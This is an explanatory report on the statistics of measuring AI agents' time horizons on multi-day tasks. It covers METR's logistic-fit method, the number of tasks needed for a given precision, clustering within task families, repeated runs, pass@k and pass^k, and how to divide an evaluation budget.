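# Measuring AI agents on multi-day tasks: statistical precision and cost

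## What a time horizon is and why long tasks are hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evaluators often describe an agent's capability by its time horizon, the length of task at which they expect it to succeed half the time. They measure a task's length by the hours a skilled person would need to complete it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the first such measurements in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against model release dates is now often cited in debates about how fast AI is advancing.

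By 2026 the tasks behind the chart were no longer enough to measure the most capable agents. In May, when METR published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice to the chart on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new systems: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The notice was still there in August. The suite had too few tasks of 16 hours (two days' work) or longer to show how far beyond that length an agent could go. In November METR published its next results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),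 but the full title of METR's report still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method, which was designed to measure many years of progress on one scale. An ordinary test suite covers a narrow range of difficulty, so early agents fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it, and in both cases the scores don't distinguish between agents. Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a human puts two-second and two-day tasks on the same scale.

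There was also some reason to expect agents to find longer tasks harder. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that agents seemed to fail more from struggling to string many steps together than from lacking the skill for any single step. David Rein, a METR researcher, also said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that models could solve olympiad mathematics and still fail at chores slightly harder than booking a flight.

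The work starts with a set of self-contained tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the quickest in the original suite of 170 tasks (TH1) is picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, and the 16-hour notice applied to this version, TH1.1.

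Some tasks are very similar, such as making a three-by-three crossword and making a five-by-five one. An agent that can do one can probably do the other, so the second result adds little information. METR therefore groups similar tasks, whose results tend to rise and fall together, into task families. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 79 families among the 228 tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

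Professionals with relevant experience then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time, or uses an estimate if there is no usable attempt. The geometric mean of 4 hours and 16 hours is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 10. Rein prefers the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and METR does not want the slowest to dominate the figure.

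METR then connects a model to a scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and manages the exchange between model and computer, and launches six independent runs for each task. Each run is one complete attempt, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce, and ends in success or failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

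Each agent now has a record of passes and failures on tasks from a few seconds to 30 hours long. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped curve, to that record:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human time of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting sets the other two numbers, h and β, to match the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by 2^β. Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2 instead, which multiplies β by about 0.69 and leaves the horizon unchanged.

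Reading off the horizon for some other success rate is a matter of rearranging. The curve is the same thing as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and the human time at which the agent succeeds with probability p is

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and a slope of β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is roughly 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. The gap was smaller in the 2025 data. The 80% horizons there were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

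The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, including rates the data cannot support. At 99%, it gives this agent a horizon of 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The same example helps show why the upper end is difficult to measure. The agent succeeds on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, so tripling the length lowers its success rate by only 16 percentage points. To tell whether the 50% crossing is nearer to 8 hours or to 24, an evaluator has to distinguish between those two rates using the few day-long tasks in the suite.

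Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon more generally, without relying on the logistic curve. Let p(t) be the agent's average success rate on tasks with human time t, taken over an unlimited supply of tasks of the same kind. If p(t) always falls as t grows, the horizon at success rate q is the human time at which p(t) equals q. The curve METR fits is one way to estimate this horizon.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as runs, so an agent can have a 12-hour horizon even if it always solves some 12-hour tasks and never solves others. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the 2025 work, wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The figures on METR's chart come mostly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

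### Whose hours, and what counts as one task

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need, which is used to measure how hard a task is. The time the agent spends does not enter the calculation, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. They often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error. METR does not publish the agents' times, which vary a good deal depending on the scaffold and on which company serves the model.

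How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, such as freelance contractors or recent hires. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. So an eight-hour task on this scale may take an experienced employee much less than a day, and an eight-hour horizon is no evidence that an agent could replace that employee for a day.

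This report calls a task long if it takes a person at least eight hours, a full working day. METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat the same kind of work. Under its definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to each other. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts is excluded for the same reason. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

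That rule works better for tasks that take hours than for tasks that take weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job at all. A day-long job, such as writing a simple browser game, can be split, but the parts keep interfering with one another. A team can usually divide a month-long job and may well finish it sooner by doing so. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that many projects of several months are made up of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that could reliably do two-week tasks might be able to keep going on projects of any size, and its time horizon would no longer mean much.

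Cotra doubts that large projects would divide so neatly. People working on them benefit from an understanding of the whole that no list of assignments captures, and splitting a six-month project into pieces that strangers could carry out might take two months. She also passes on a colleague's suggestion that evaluators use the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need working alone. Whether a task can be divided matters to anyone building a suite of week-long tasks, because a 40-hour task that splits into five independent one-day pieces tests something different from one that doesn't, even though both have the same measured length.

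### What an estimate can and cannot settle

A task suite is a sample, so if METR's staff had written 228 other tasks of the same general kind, each agent's fitted horizon would have been somewhat higher or lower. A confidence interval indicates how much. It is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, if the study were repeated many times. The true value here is the horizon an evaluator would find with an unlimited supply of such tasks.

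In a note for METR, Kwa gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples from its own data thousands of times and recomputing the horizon for each. In 2.5% of those samples, which happened to contain harder tasks, the horizon fell below the lower limit. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty in what the procedure varies. If every sample reuses the same human times, the interval does not widen to account for errors in those times.

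Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose a new agent has double the horizon of the one above, 24 hours instead of 12, with the same slope. Its success rate on 16-hour tasks would be 56%, compared with 46% for the older agent. With ten such tasks, that is one extra success, which luck could easily produce or hide, so the suite has little power to detect the improvement. Finding no clear difference would therefore be weak evidence that the two agents are equal. The research group Epoch AI had this problem when it looked for a speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the data on one benchmark covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, which was too short to give much chance of detecting a break in the trend.

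A published horizon can be wrong for several reasons. With too few tasks, the estimate depends heavily on which ones the designers happened to write. An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a few runs give only a rough idea of its success rate. The recorded human time for a task may rest on one or two attempts or on a guess, so it can differ from the time skilled people would typically need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's fit treats the recorded time as exact. The choice of curve also matters, because a logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, and a curve of a different shape fitted to the same results can cross the 50% line at a different task length. Finally, the tasks may be unlike real work, which seldom comes with an automatic scorer and often involves other people, changing circumstances and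 irreversible mistakes.

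## Sampling theory: how many tasks a confident estimate needs

An evaluator can estimate how many tasks a horizon estimate needs before building any of them. The example agent from the previous section has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. Locating its horizon to within a factor of two either way takes about 89 tasks of roughly 12 hours each. METR's TH1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.

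*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply, called the super-population. In practice, tasks aren't drawn at random, because designers write the ones they know how to build and score. Sampling formulas therefore estimate the error from having too few tasks, but not the error from having the wrong kind of tasks.

### Locating one agent's horizon

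Suppose an agent attempts n unrelated tasks, all with human times close to its 50% horizon, and the evaluator records one outcome for each. Every outcome is then like a coin toss, and the share of successes has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.5/√n. Near the horizon, the logistic curve falls by β/4 for each unit of ln t. An error in the success rate therefore becomes an error in ln h that is 4/β times as large:

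SE(ln h) ≈ (4/β)(0.5/√n) = 2/(β√n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Adding ln F to a logarithm multiplies the original number by F, so an interval of a factor F either way requires 1.96 × 2/(β√n) = ln F. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 4(1.96/(β ln F))²

| Interval, as a factor either way | Tasks at β = 0.6 | Tasks at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | 89 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 260 | 93 |
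| 1.1 | about 4,700 | about 1,700 |

With 31 tasks and a slope of 0.6, the interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for a 12-hour horizon it runs from under 4 hours to 39 hours. With 14 tasks, it would run from 2 hours to 69 hours. Kwa wrote for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. As the last row of the table shows, existing suites are far from able to measure such a gap.

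The required number of tasks, n, depends on the square of both the slope, β, and the precision term, ln F, so halving the slope quadruples n. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in METR's suite are about equally hard for AI agents, and they warn that difficulty could also level off over some range of tasks longer than those in the present suite. An evaluator whose new tasks fell in such a range would need far more of them than the table suggests.

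The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the slope, that the tasks are independent and near the horizon, and that each task produces one outcome. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real suite.

### Tasks far from the horizon and an unknown slope

A task gives the most information about the horizon when the agent has an even chance of passing it. If the agent was almost certain to pass, a pass barely changes the estimate. A task that the agent passes with probability p gives 4p(1 − p) times as much information as a task at the horizon. For the example agent, a one-hour task gives 60% as much information as a 12-hour one, a one-minute task 7%, and a three-second task about 1%. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this point about TH1.1, which has 228 tasks in total but few at lengths where the best agents succeed about half the time.

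Those percentages assume that the slope is known. METR estimates the slope and the horizon from the same results, so an error in the slope shifts the horizon estimate unless the tasks are centred on the horizon. If d is the distance, in units of ln t, between the horizon and the average task, and s is the standard deviation of ln t across the tasks, then estimating the slope multiplies the variance of ln h by roughly 1 + (d/s)².

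Having to estimate the slope widens the interval only slightly if the agent's horizon is within the range of task lengths, but greatly if it is outside. With 31 tasks spread evenly on a log scale from 8 to 30 hours, the interval for an agent with a 12-hour horizon widens from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of about 4. For an agent with a 48-hour horizon, the interval is a factor of more than 40 either way, which is almost useless. The fitted line has to be extended well past the longest task, so a small change in its slope moves the estimated horizon by days.

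Adding shorter tasks increases s and makes the slope estimate more stable. This is one reason METR's published intervals have often been about a factor of two either way, which is narrower than the number of long tasks would suggest. But the gain depends on the logistic curve being right over the whole range of task lengths, because failures on tasks of a few minutes then affect the estimate at 12 hours.

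Evaluators can instead give all agents the same slope and estimate it from their pooled results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, tested this by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each agent's results on it. The shared slope predicted these results better than separate slopes for each agent, and better than the other curves tested. Fitting separate slopes apparently adds more error than it removes. The known-slope formula is therefore a fair approximation when evaluators have already tested many agents on the suite, provided that a new agent's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as theirs did.

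### Similar tasks in one family

Ten versions of one task do not count as ten tasks. Let r be the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between families rather than within them. If every family has m tasks, survey statisticians multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, and the effective sample size is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

When r is zero, tasks in a family are no more alike than any others, and n_eff equals n. When r is one, each family counts as a single task. If the 31 long tasks came in families of about three with r = 0.5, they would give about as much information as 15 independent tasks, and the interval for the example agent would widen from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 5.3.

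METR's square-root weighting counts a family of nine tasks as three, which matches this formula when r is 0.25. It counts a family of four as two, which matches when r is 0.33. The rule is therefore a reasonable compromise if results within a family are only weakly correlated, but it gives large families too much weight if their results nearly always agree.

Measured values of r vary widely. Miller found that adjusting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In effect, the test had about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

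Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared samples of the same size drawn from many sources and from few. One of the test sets, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details of each problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a model's score varied from draw to draw. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score in only 51% of draws. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so going from five problems per template to ten, with the number of templates fixed, would have reduced the standard deviation by only 2%.

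Software tasks from the same project were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to 12 open-source projects, r was typically below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Families in a long-task suite could fall anywhere between these software tasks, which may share little beyond a codebase, and two sizes of the same crossword puzzle, which are nearly the same task.

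A suite with few families also provides little information about r. Qiu resampled whole templates or projects from the evaluated set to allow for clustering. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one. Estimating r from earlier agents' results on the same benchmark worked much better. Three earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. METR could do the same, because it has results for many agents on the same tasks. Its 31 long tasks belong to at most 31 families, so they provide little information about r by themselves.

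### Intervals from small samples

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The approximation is good for 1,000 tasks but can be bad for ten. If an agent passes nine tasks out of ten, the usual interval is 90% plus or minus 19 points, which extends past 100%. If it passes all ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though ten passes don't prove that the agent never fails.

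Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test how often different kinds of confidence interval contain the true success rate. They drew success rates at random and generated test results from them for sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. Even at 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, the resampling kind that METR publishes, also fell short of their stated level.

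For a single agent on independent questions, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did better. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is statistically compatible with the result. It runs from 60% to 98% for nine passes out of ten, and from 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For questions in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true success rate as often as claimed at every sample size.

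The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because they draw the true rates from the same distribution that those methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions and found that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Miller recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but has tests with many questions in mind, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A suite with a dozen tasks near the horizon is clearly small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' warning to apply.

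For time horizons, the problem is worst among the longest tasks in the suite. An agent that passes 80% of two-day tasks has about a one in nine chance of passing ten out of ten. Ten passes would give an evaluator a lower limit for the horizon but not an upper one. The curve fit still produces an upper limit by extending the slope, so that limit depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### More tasks or more runs

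Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks is an easy way to collect more outcomes, but it removes only one of two sources of error. Let σ_b² be the between-task variance, which measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. Let σ_w² be the within-task variance, the average variation from run to run on the same task. With k runs on each of n tasks, the variance of the mean success rate is

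σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first as it was. Only more tasks reduce both.

Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks near its horizon, never passes another third, and passes each of the rest half the time. Its average success rate is 50%. The first two groups each differ from that average by 0.5, so σ_b² = (2/3)(0.25) = 1/6. Only the last group varies from run to run, so σ_w² = (1/3)(0.25) = 1/12. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs tend to give the same result, but the exact thirds are assumed for convenience.

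With 31 tasks, the standard error is then 9.0 percentage points at one run per task, 7.6 at six runs and 7.3 at infinitely many. The interval for the horizon narrows from a factor of 3.2 to 2.7 and then 2.6. Six runs per task are therefore worth having, but more runs add almost no precision.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent understates the standard error unless every task has the same success rate. Six runs on each of 31 tasks produce 186 outcomes, and pooling them as if they were independent gives a standard error of 3.7 points, half the real figure. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this pooled formula alongside the correct two-term formula. Miller warns against pooling and recommends averaging the runs on each task first, then calculating the standard error across tasks.

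Repeated runs help more when within-task variance is a larger share of the total. In Miller's own example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Repeated runs can then remove up to two-thirds of the total variance, compared with one-third in the pattern above. Mustahsan and colleagues estimated the two variances by running agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of research questions that call for tools such as web search. The between-task share of the total was 30% for GPT-4o on the hardest questions and 77% for GPT-5 on the easiest. In the pattern above it is 67%, which is within that range. But they stopped each run after two minutes, so their figures are weak evidence about tasks that take people days.

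If the total number of runs is fixed and tasks are freely available, running as many different tasks as possible, once each, gives the most precise estimate. With nk fixed, the second term in the variance is constant, and the first falls as n rises. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%. The supply of long tasks runs out quickly, and repeating them is then the only way to use a larger computing budget.

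### Telling two agents apart

Evaluators often care less about an agent's exact horizon than about whether it is longer than that of the agent before it. Suppose that two agents attempt the same n tasks, with one outcome per task, and let ρ be the correlation between the two estimates of ln h. Each estimate has a variance of 4/(nβ²), so the variance of their difference is 8(1 − ρ)/(nβ²). To detect a ratio R between the horizons in 80% of studies, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, ln R has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). This gives

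n ≈ 8(1 − ρ)(2.8/(β ln R))²

Detecting a doubling at a slope of 0.6 takes about 363 tasks if the estimates are uncorrelated and 109 if ρ is 0.7. The numbers are large because a doubling adds only about 10 percentage points to the success rate near the horizon.

The correlation helps because both agents face the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, both estimates come out too high, and the error largely cancels in the comparison. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and Kwa gives it as the reason METR's comparisons are a bit more precise than its separate intervals. Two agents can therefore differ clearly even when their intervals overlap, since much of the uncertainty in each interval comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both agents.

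Miller gives the equivalent formula for success rates:

n = 2.8²(ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k)/δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' true success rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their within-task variances. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions when there is no variation between runs. That figure uses ω² = 1/9, but the example's stated assumptions (success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give ω² = 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. Both figures far exceed the number of tasks in any suite of long tasks.

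A rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) suggests that ρ is about 0.5. The paper compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that, with one attempt per question, the variance of the difference between two similar models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. If their scores were uncorrelated, the variance of the difference would be twice as large. With ρ at 0.5, detecting a doubling would take about 181 tasks.

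Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison of two agents than in measuring a single agent. Pairing cancels variation between tasks but not the randomness in each agent's runs, because the two agents' runs vary independently. Wang found that in most paired comparisons the noise from runs was larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and repeated attempts reduced the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

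The one-third pattern shows the same effect. If the agreement between the two agents gives a ρ of 0.5 at one run per task, six runs per task raise ρ to about 0.7 and also reduce each agent's own variance. Together, these changes reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a doubling from 181 to 81. For a single agent, the same six runs reduce the number needed for a factor-of-two interval only from 89 to 64.

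With 31 tasks near the horizon and six runs each, an evaluator would still have only a 41% chance of detecting a doubling of the horizon. The evaluator could reliably distinguish two agents only if one's horizon were about three times the other's. Wang's results come mostly from short questions and from models similar enough to fail on the same questions, so a new agent with unfamiliar strengths could be even harder to compare.

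Evaluators may hope to save money by running only part of an existing suite. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results to find how many tasks are needed to reach the full suite's verdict on which of two agents is better. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if wrong verdicts in each direction stayed within 5%, no more than a quarter of comparisons remained undecided, and the tasks covered every group in the suite. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks. Tau-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. The full suite's verdict depended only on which agent scored higher, so a single task could decide it when the scores were close. Because Huang measured agreement with the full suite rather than with the super-population, even perfect agreement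 with a 31-task suite would leave open whether another 31 tasks would rank the agents the same way.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Long tasks cost money to write and time before any agent attempts them, and every run then costs more. Let C be the cost of preparing one task and c the cost of one run. A budget B pays for n = B/(C + kc) tasks with k runs each. Putting this into the variance gives

(C + kc)(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)/B

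Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One is kcσ_b², which grows with the number of runs, and the other is Cσ_w²/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

k* = √((C/c)(σ_w²/σ_b²))

Suppose, for illustration, that a task costs $20,000 to prepare. In the one-third pattern, σ_w²/σ_b² is one half. If a run costs $200, the best number of runs per task is √(100 × 0.5), or about seven. If a run costs $5,000, it is √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.4, which means one or two runs.

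At the higher price, a factor-of-two interval for the example agent costs about $2.2 million with either 89 tasks run once or 74 tasks run twice. Six runs per task would reduce the number of tasks to 64 but raise the cost to $3.2 million. Six runs per task is sensible when runs are cheap, but wasteful when each one costs thousands of dollars.

Comparing two agents justifies more runs per task, because pairing removes much of the between-task variance. With the same illustrative prices and the agreement assumed earlier, the best number of runs per agent on each task is ten at $200 a run and two at $5,000.

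An evaluator who expects to reuse a suite should spread the preparation cost over all the agents it will test. With ten agents, a $20,000 task costs $2,000 per agent. If each run costs $200, the best number of runs per task for a single agent's estimate then falls from seven to about two, and the money saved on runs should go into more tasks. Evaluators can seldom trade runs for tasks this freely, since they often build a suite under one budget and run agents under another. Once the task budget is spent, they can only decide how many runs to buy.

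### Why a 99% horizon needs about 300 tasks in each length band

Finding the task length at which an agent almost never fails takes far more tasks. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The note does not derive this number, but a simple calculation gives the same answer. An agent that passes 99% of tasks has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of passing n independent tasks in a row, which falls to 5% at n = 299. So about 300 passes without a failure are enough to rule out a success rate of 99% or lower at the usual 95% confidence level.

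Thirty-one tasks are too few for a confident estimate of a high success rate. An agent with a 99% success rate would have a 73% chance of passing all of them, but an agent with a 95% success rate, which fails five times as often, would still have a 20% chance. Even 300 tasks give only a rough estimate. If an agent passes 297 of them, the Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%.

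The evaluator needs 300 tasks in each band of task length to see where success drops below 99%. If each band covered a doubling of human time, ten bands would stretch from one minute to 17 hours and contain 3,000 tasks, thirteen times as many as TH1.1. A fitted curve could in principle pool data across bands, as it does at 50%, but its shape is uncertain near 99% because an agent's rare failures on easy tasks may be unrelated to their length.

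The tasks also have to be varied. An agent that is 99% reliable overall may fail every time on some uncommon kind of task, and a suite without that kind would miss the weakness. Three hundred tasks in 30 families of ten, with a correlation of r = 0.5 within families, would count as only about 55 independent tasks. Running one task 300 times would measure the agent's reliability only on that task.

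Faulty tasks distort a 99% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. If 2% of the tasks in every band have a broken scorer or impossible instructions, a perfect agent scores 98% in each band, and its 99% horizon is measured as zero. Kwa therefore asks for an error rate far below 1%. In a band of 300 tasks, a 99% success rate allows only three failures, and three impossible tasks would account for all of them. Someone would therefore have to check every failure by hand to see whether the agent or the task caused it.

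## Repeated runs: pass@k and single-attempt reliability

Two agents with the same time horizon can behave differently over repeated runs. One may pass the same half of the 12-hour tasks every time, while the other passes a different half on each run. Evaluators use three measures to tell these cases apart. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. A suite's score on each measure is the average over its tasks. METR's horizons use pass@1.

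### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

To estimate these chances for a task, an evaluator runs the agent n times and counts the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Both formulas give the expected result if the evaluator had made only k of the n runs, chosen at random. With three successes in six runs, there are 20 ways to choose three runs. One choice contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 19/20, or 0.95. One contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/20, or 0.05.

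The simpler method of raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it treats a rough estimate of the success rate as exact. For three successes in six runs, it gives a pass^3 of 0.125, while the formula above gives 0.05. If an agent passes a task half the time, its true pass^3 is 0.125. The simple method gives 0.19 on average with six runs and 0.144 with 20, while the formula above averages exactly 0.125. Using the observed rate in the same way underestimates pass@k.

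The unbiased formula gives a pass^k of zero whenever the number of successes, c, is smaller than k, so it does little to distinguish models on hard tasks where successes are rare. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark of 507 business-software tasks, even with 20 runs per task.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and credited the measure to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Making exactly k attempts at each problem gave noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used the unbiased formula for values of k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

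In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again. They ran each task repeatedly with the same instructions, but the wording of the conversations varied because language models played both the agent and the customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

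### Three suites with the same pass@1

Pass@1 alone does not determine the other two measures. In the three imaginary suites below, the agent has a pass@1 of 0.5.

| Suite | pass@8 | pass^8 | Tasks on which six runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes every task half the time | 0.996 | 0.004 | 3% |
| Agent always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| One-third pattern: agent always passes a third, never passes a third, and passes the rest half the time | 0.665 | 0.335 | 68% |

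In the first suite, retrying solves nearly every task, but any task can fail on a given attempt. In the second, retrying does not help. In all three suites, about half the runs succeed, so an evaluator who runs each task once cannot tell which suite the agent faces.

GPT-4o passed 61% of τ-bench retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, was 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had a 61% chance of success on each attempt, and 61% if the model had always passed the same 61% of tasks and failed the rest. The 25% result means that GPT-4o passed some tasks almost every time, while its success on many others varied from run to run.

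### How often runs of the same task agree

The one-third pattern follows METR's description of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times, which is too few to show that an agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing it six times in a row, and six passes out of six are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

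Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data for 26 AI systems to check how often a system's repeated runs on the same task had the same result. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets, because many tasks are so short or so long that the result is nearly certain. In the actual data, this happened in 83% of the sets.

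The extra agreement arises because every run of a task shares that task's difficulty, not because one run influences the next. Two tasks that take a person ten hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular agent, so an evaluator who knows only the human time learns a lot from the first run. Nguyen and Fithian's figure covers tasks of all lengths, so it doesn't show how well runs agree on the longest ones.

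Cotra's count for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is more direct evidence on long tasks. Of 19 software tasks that take humans more than eight hours, the agent solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. If "reliably" means on all six runs, pass@6 was 74% and pass^6 was 21%. Ten of the 19 tasks (53%) then had mixed results, compared with a third of tasks near GPT-5's horizon. If the true share were a third, ten or more tasks would have mixed results about one time in fifteen, so the count is only weak evidence that long tasks give less consistent results. With 19 tasks, the 95% interval for pass^6 is also wide, from about 9% to 43%.

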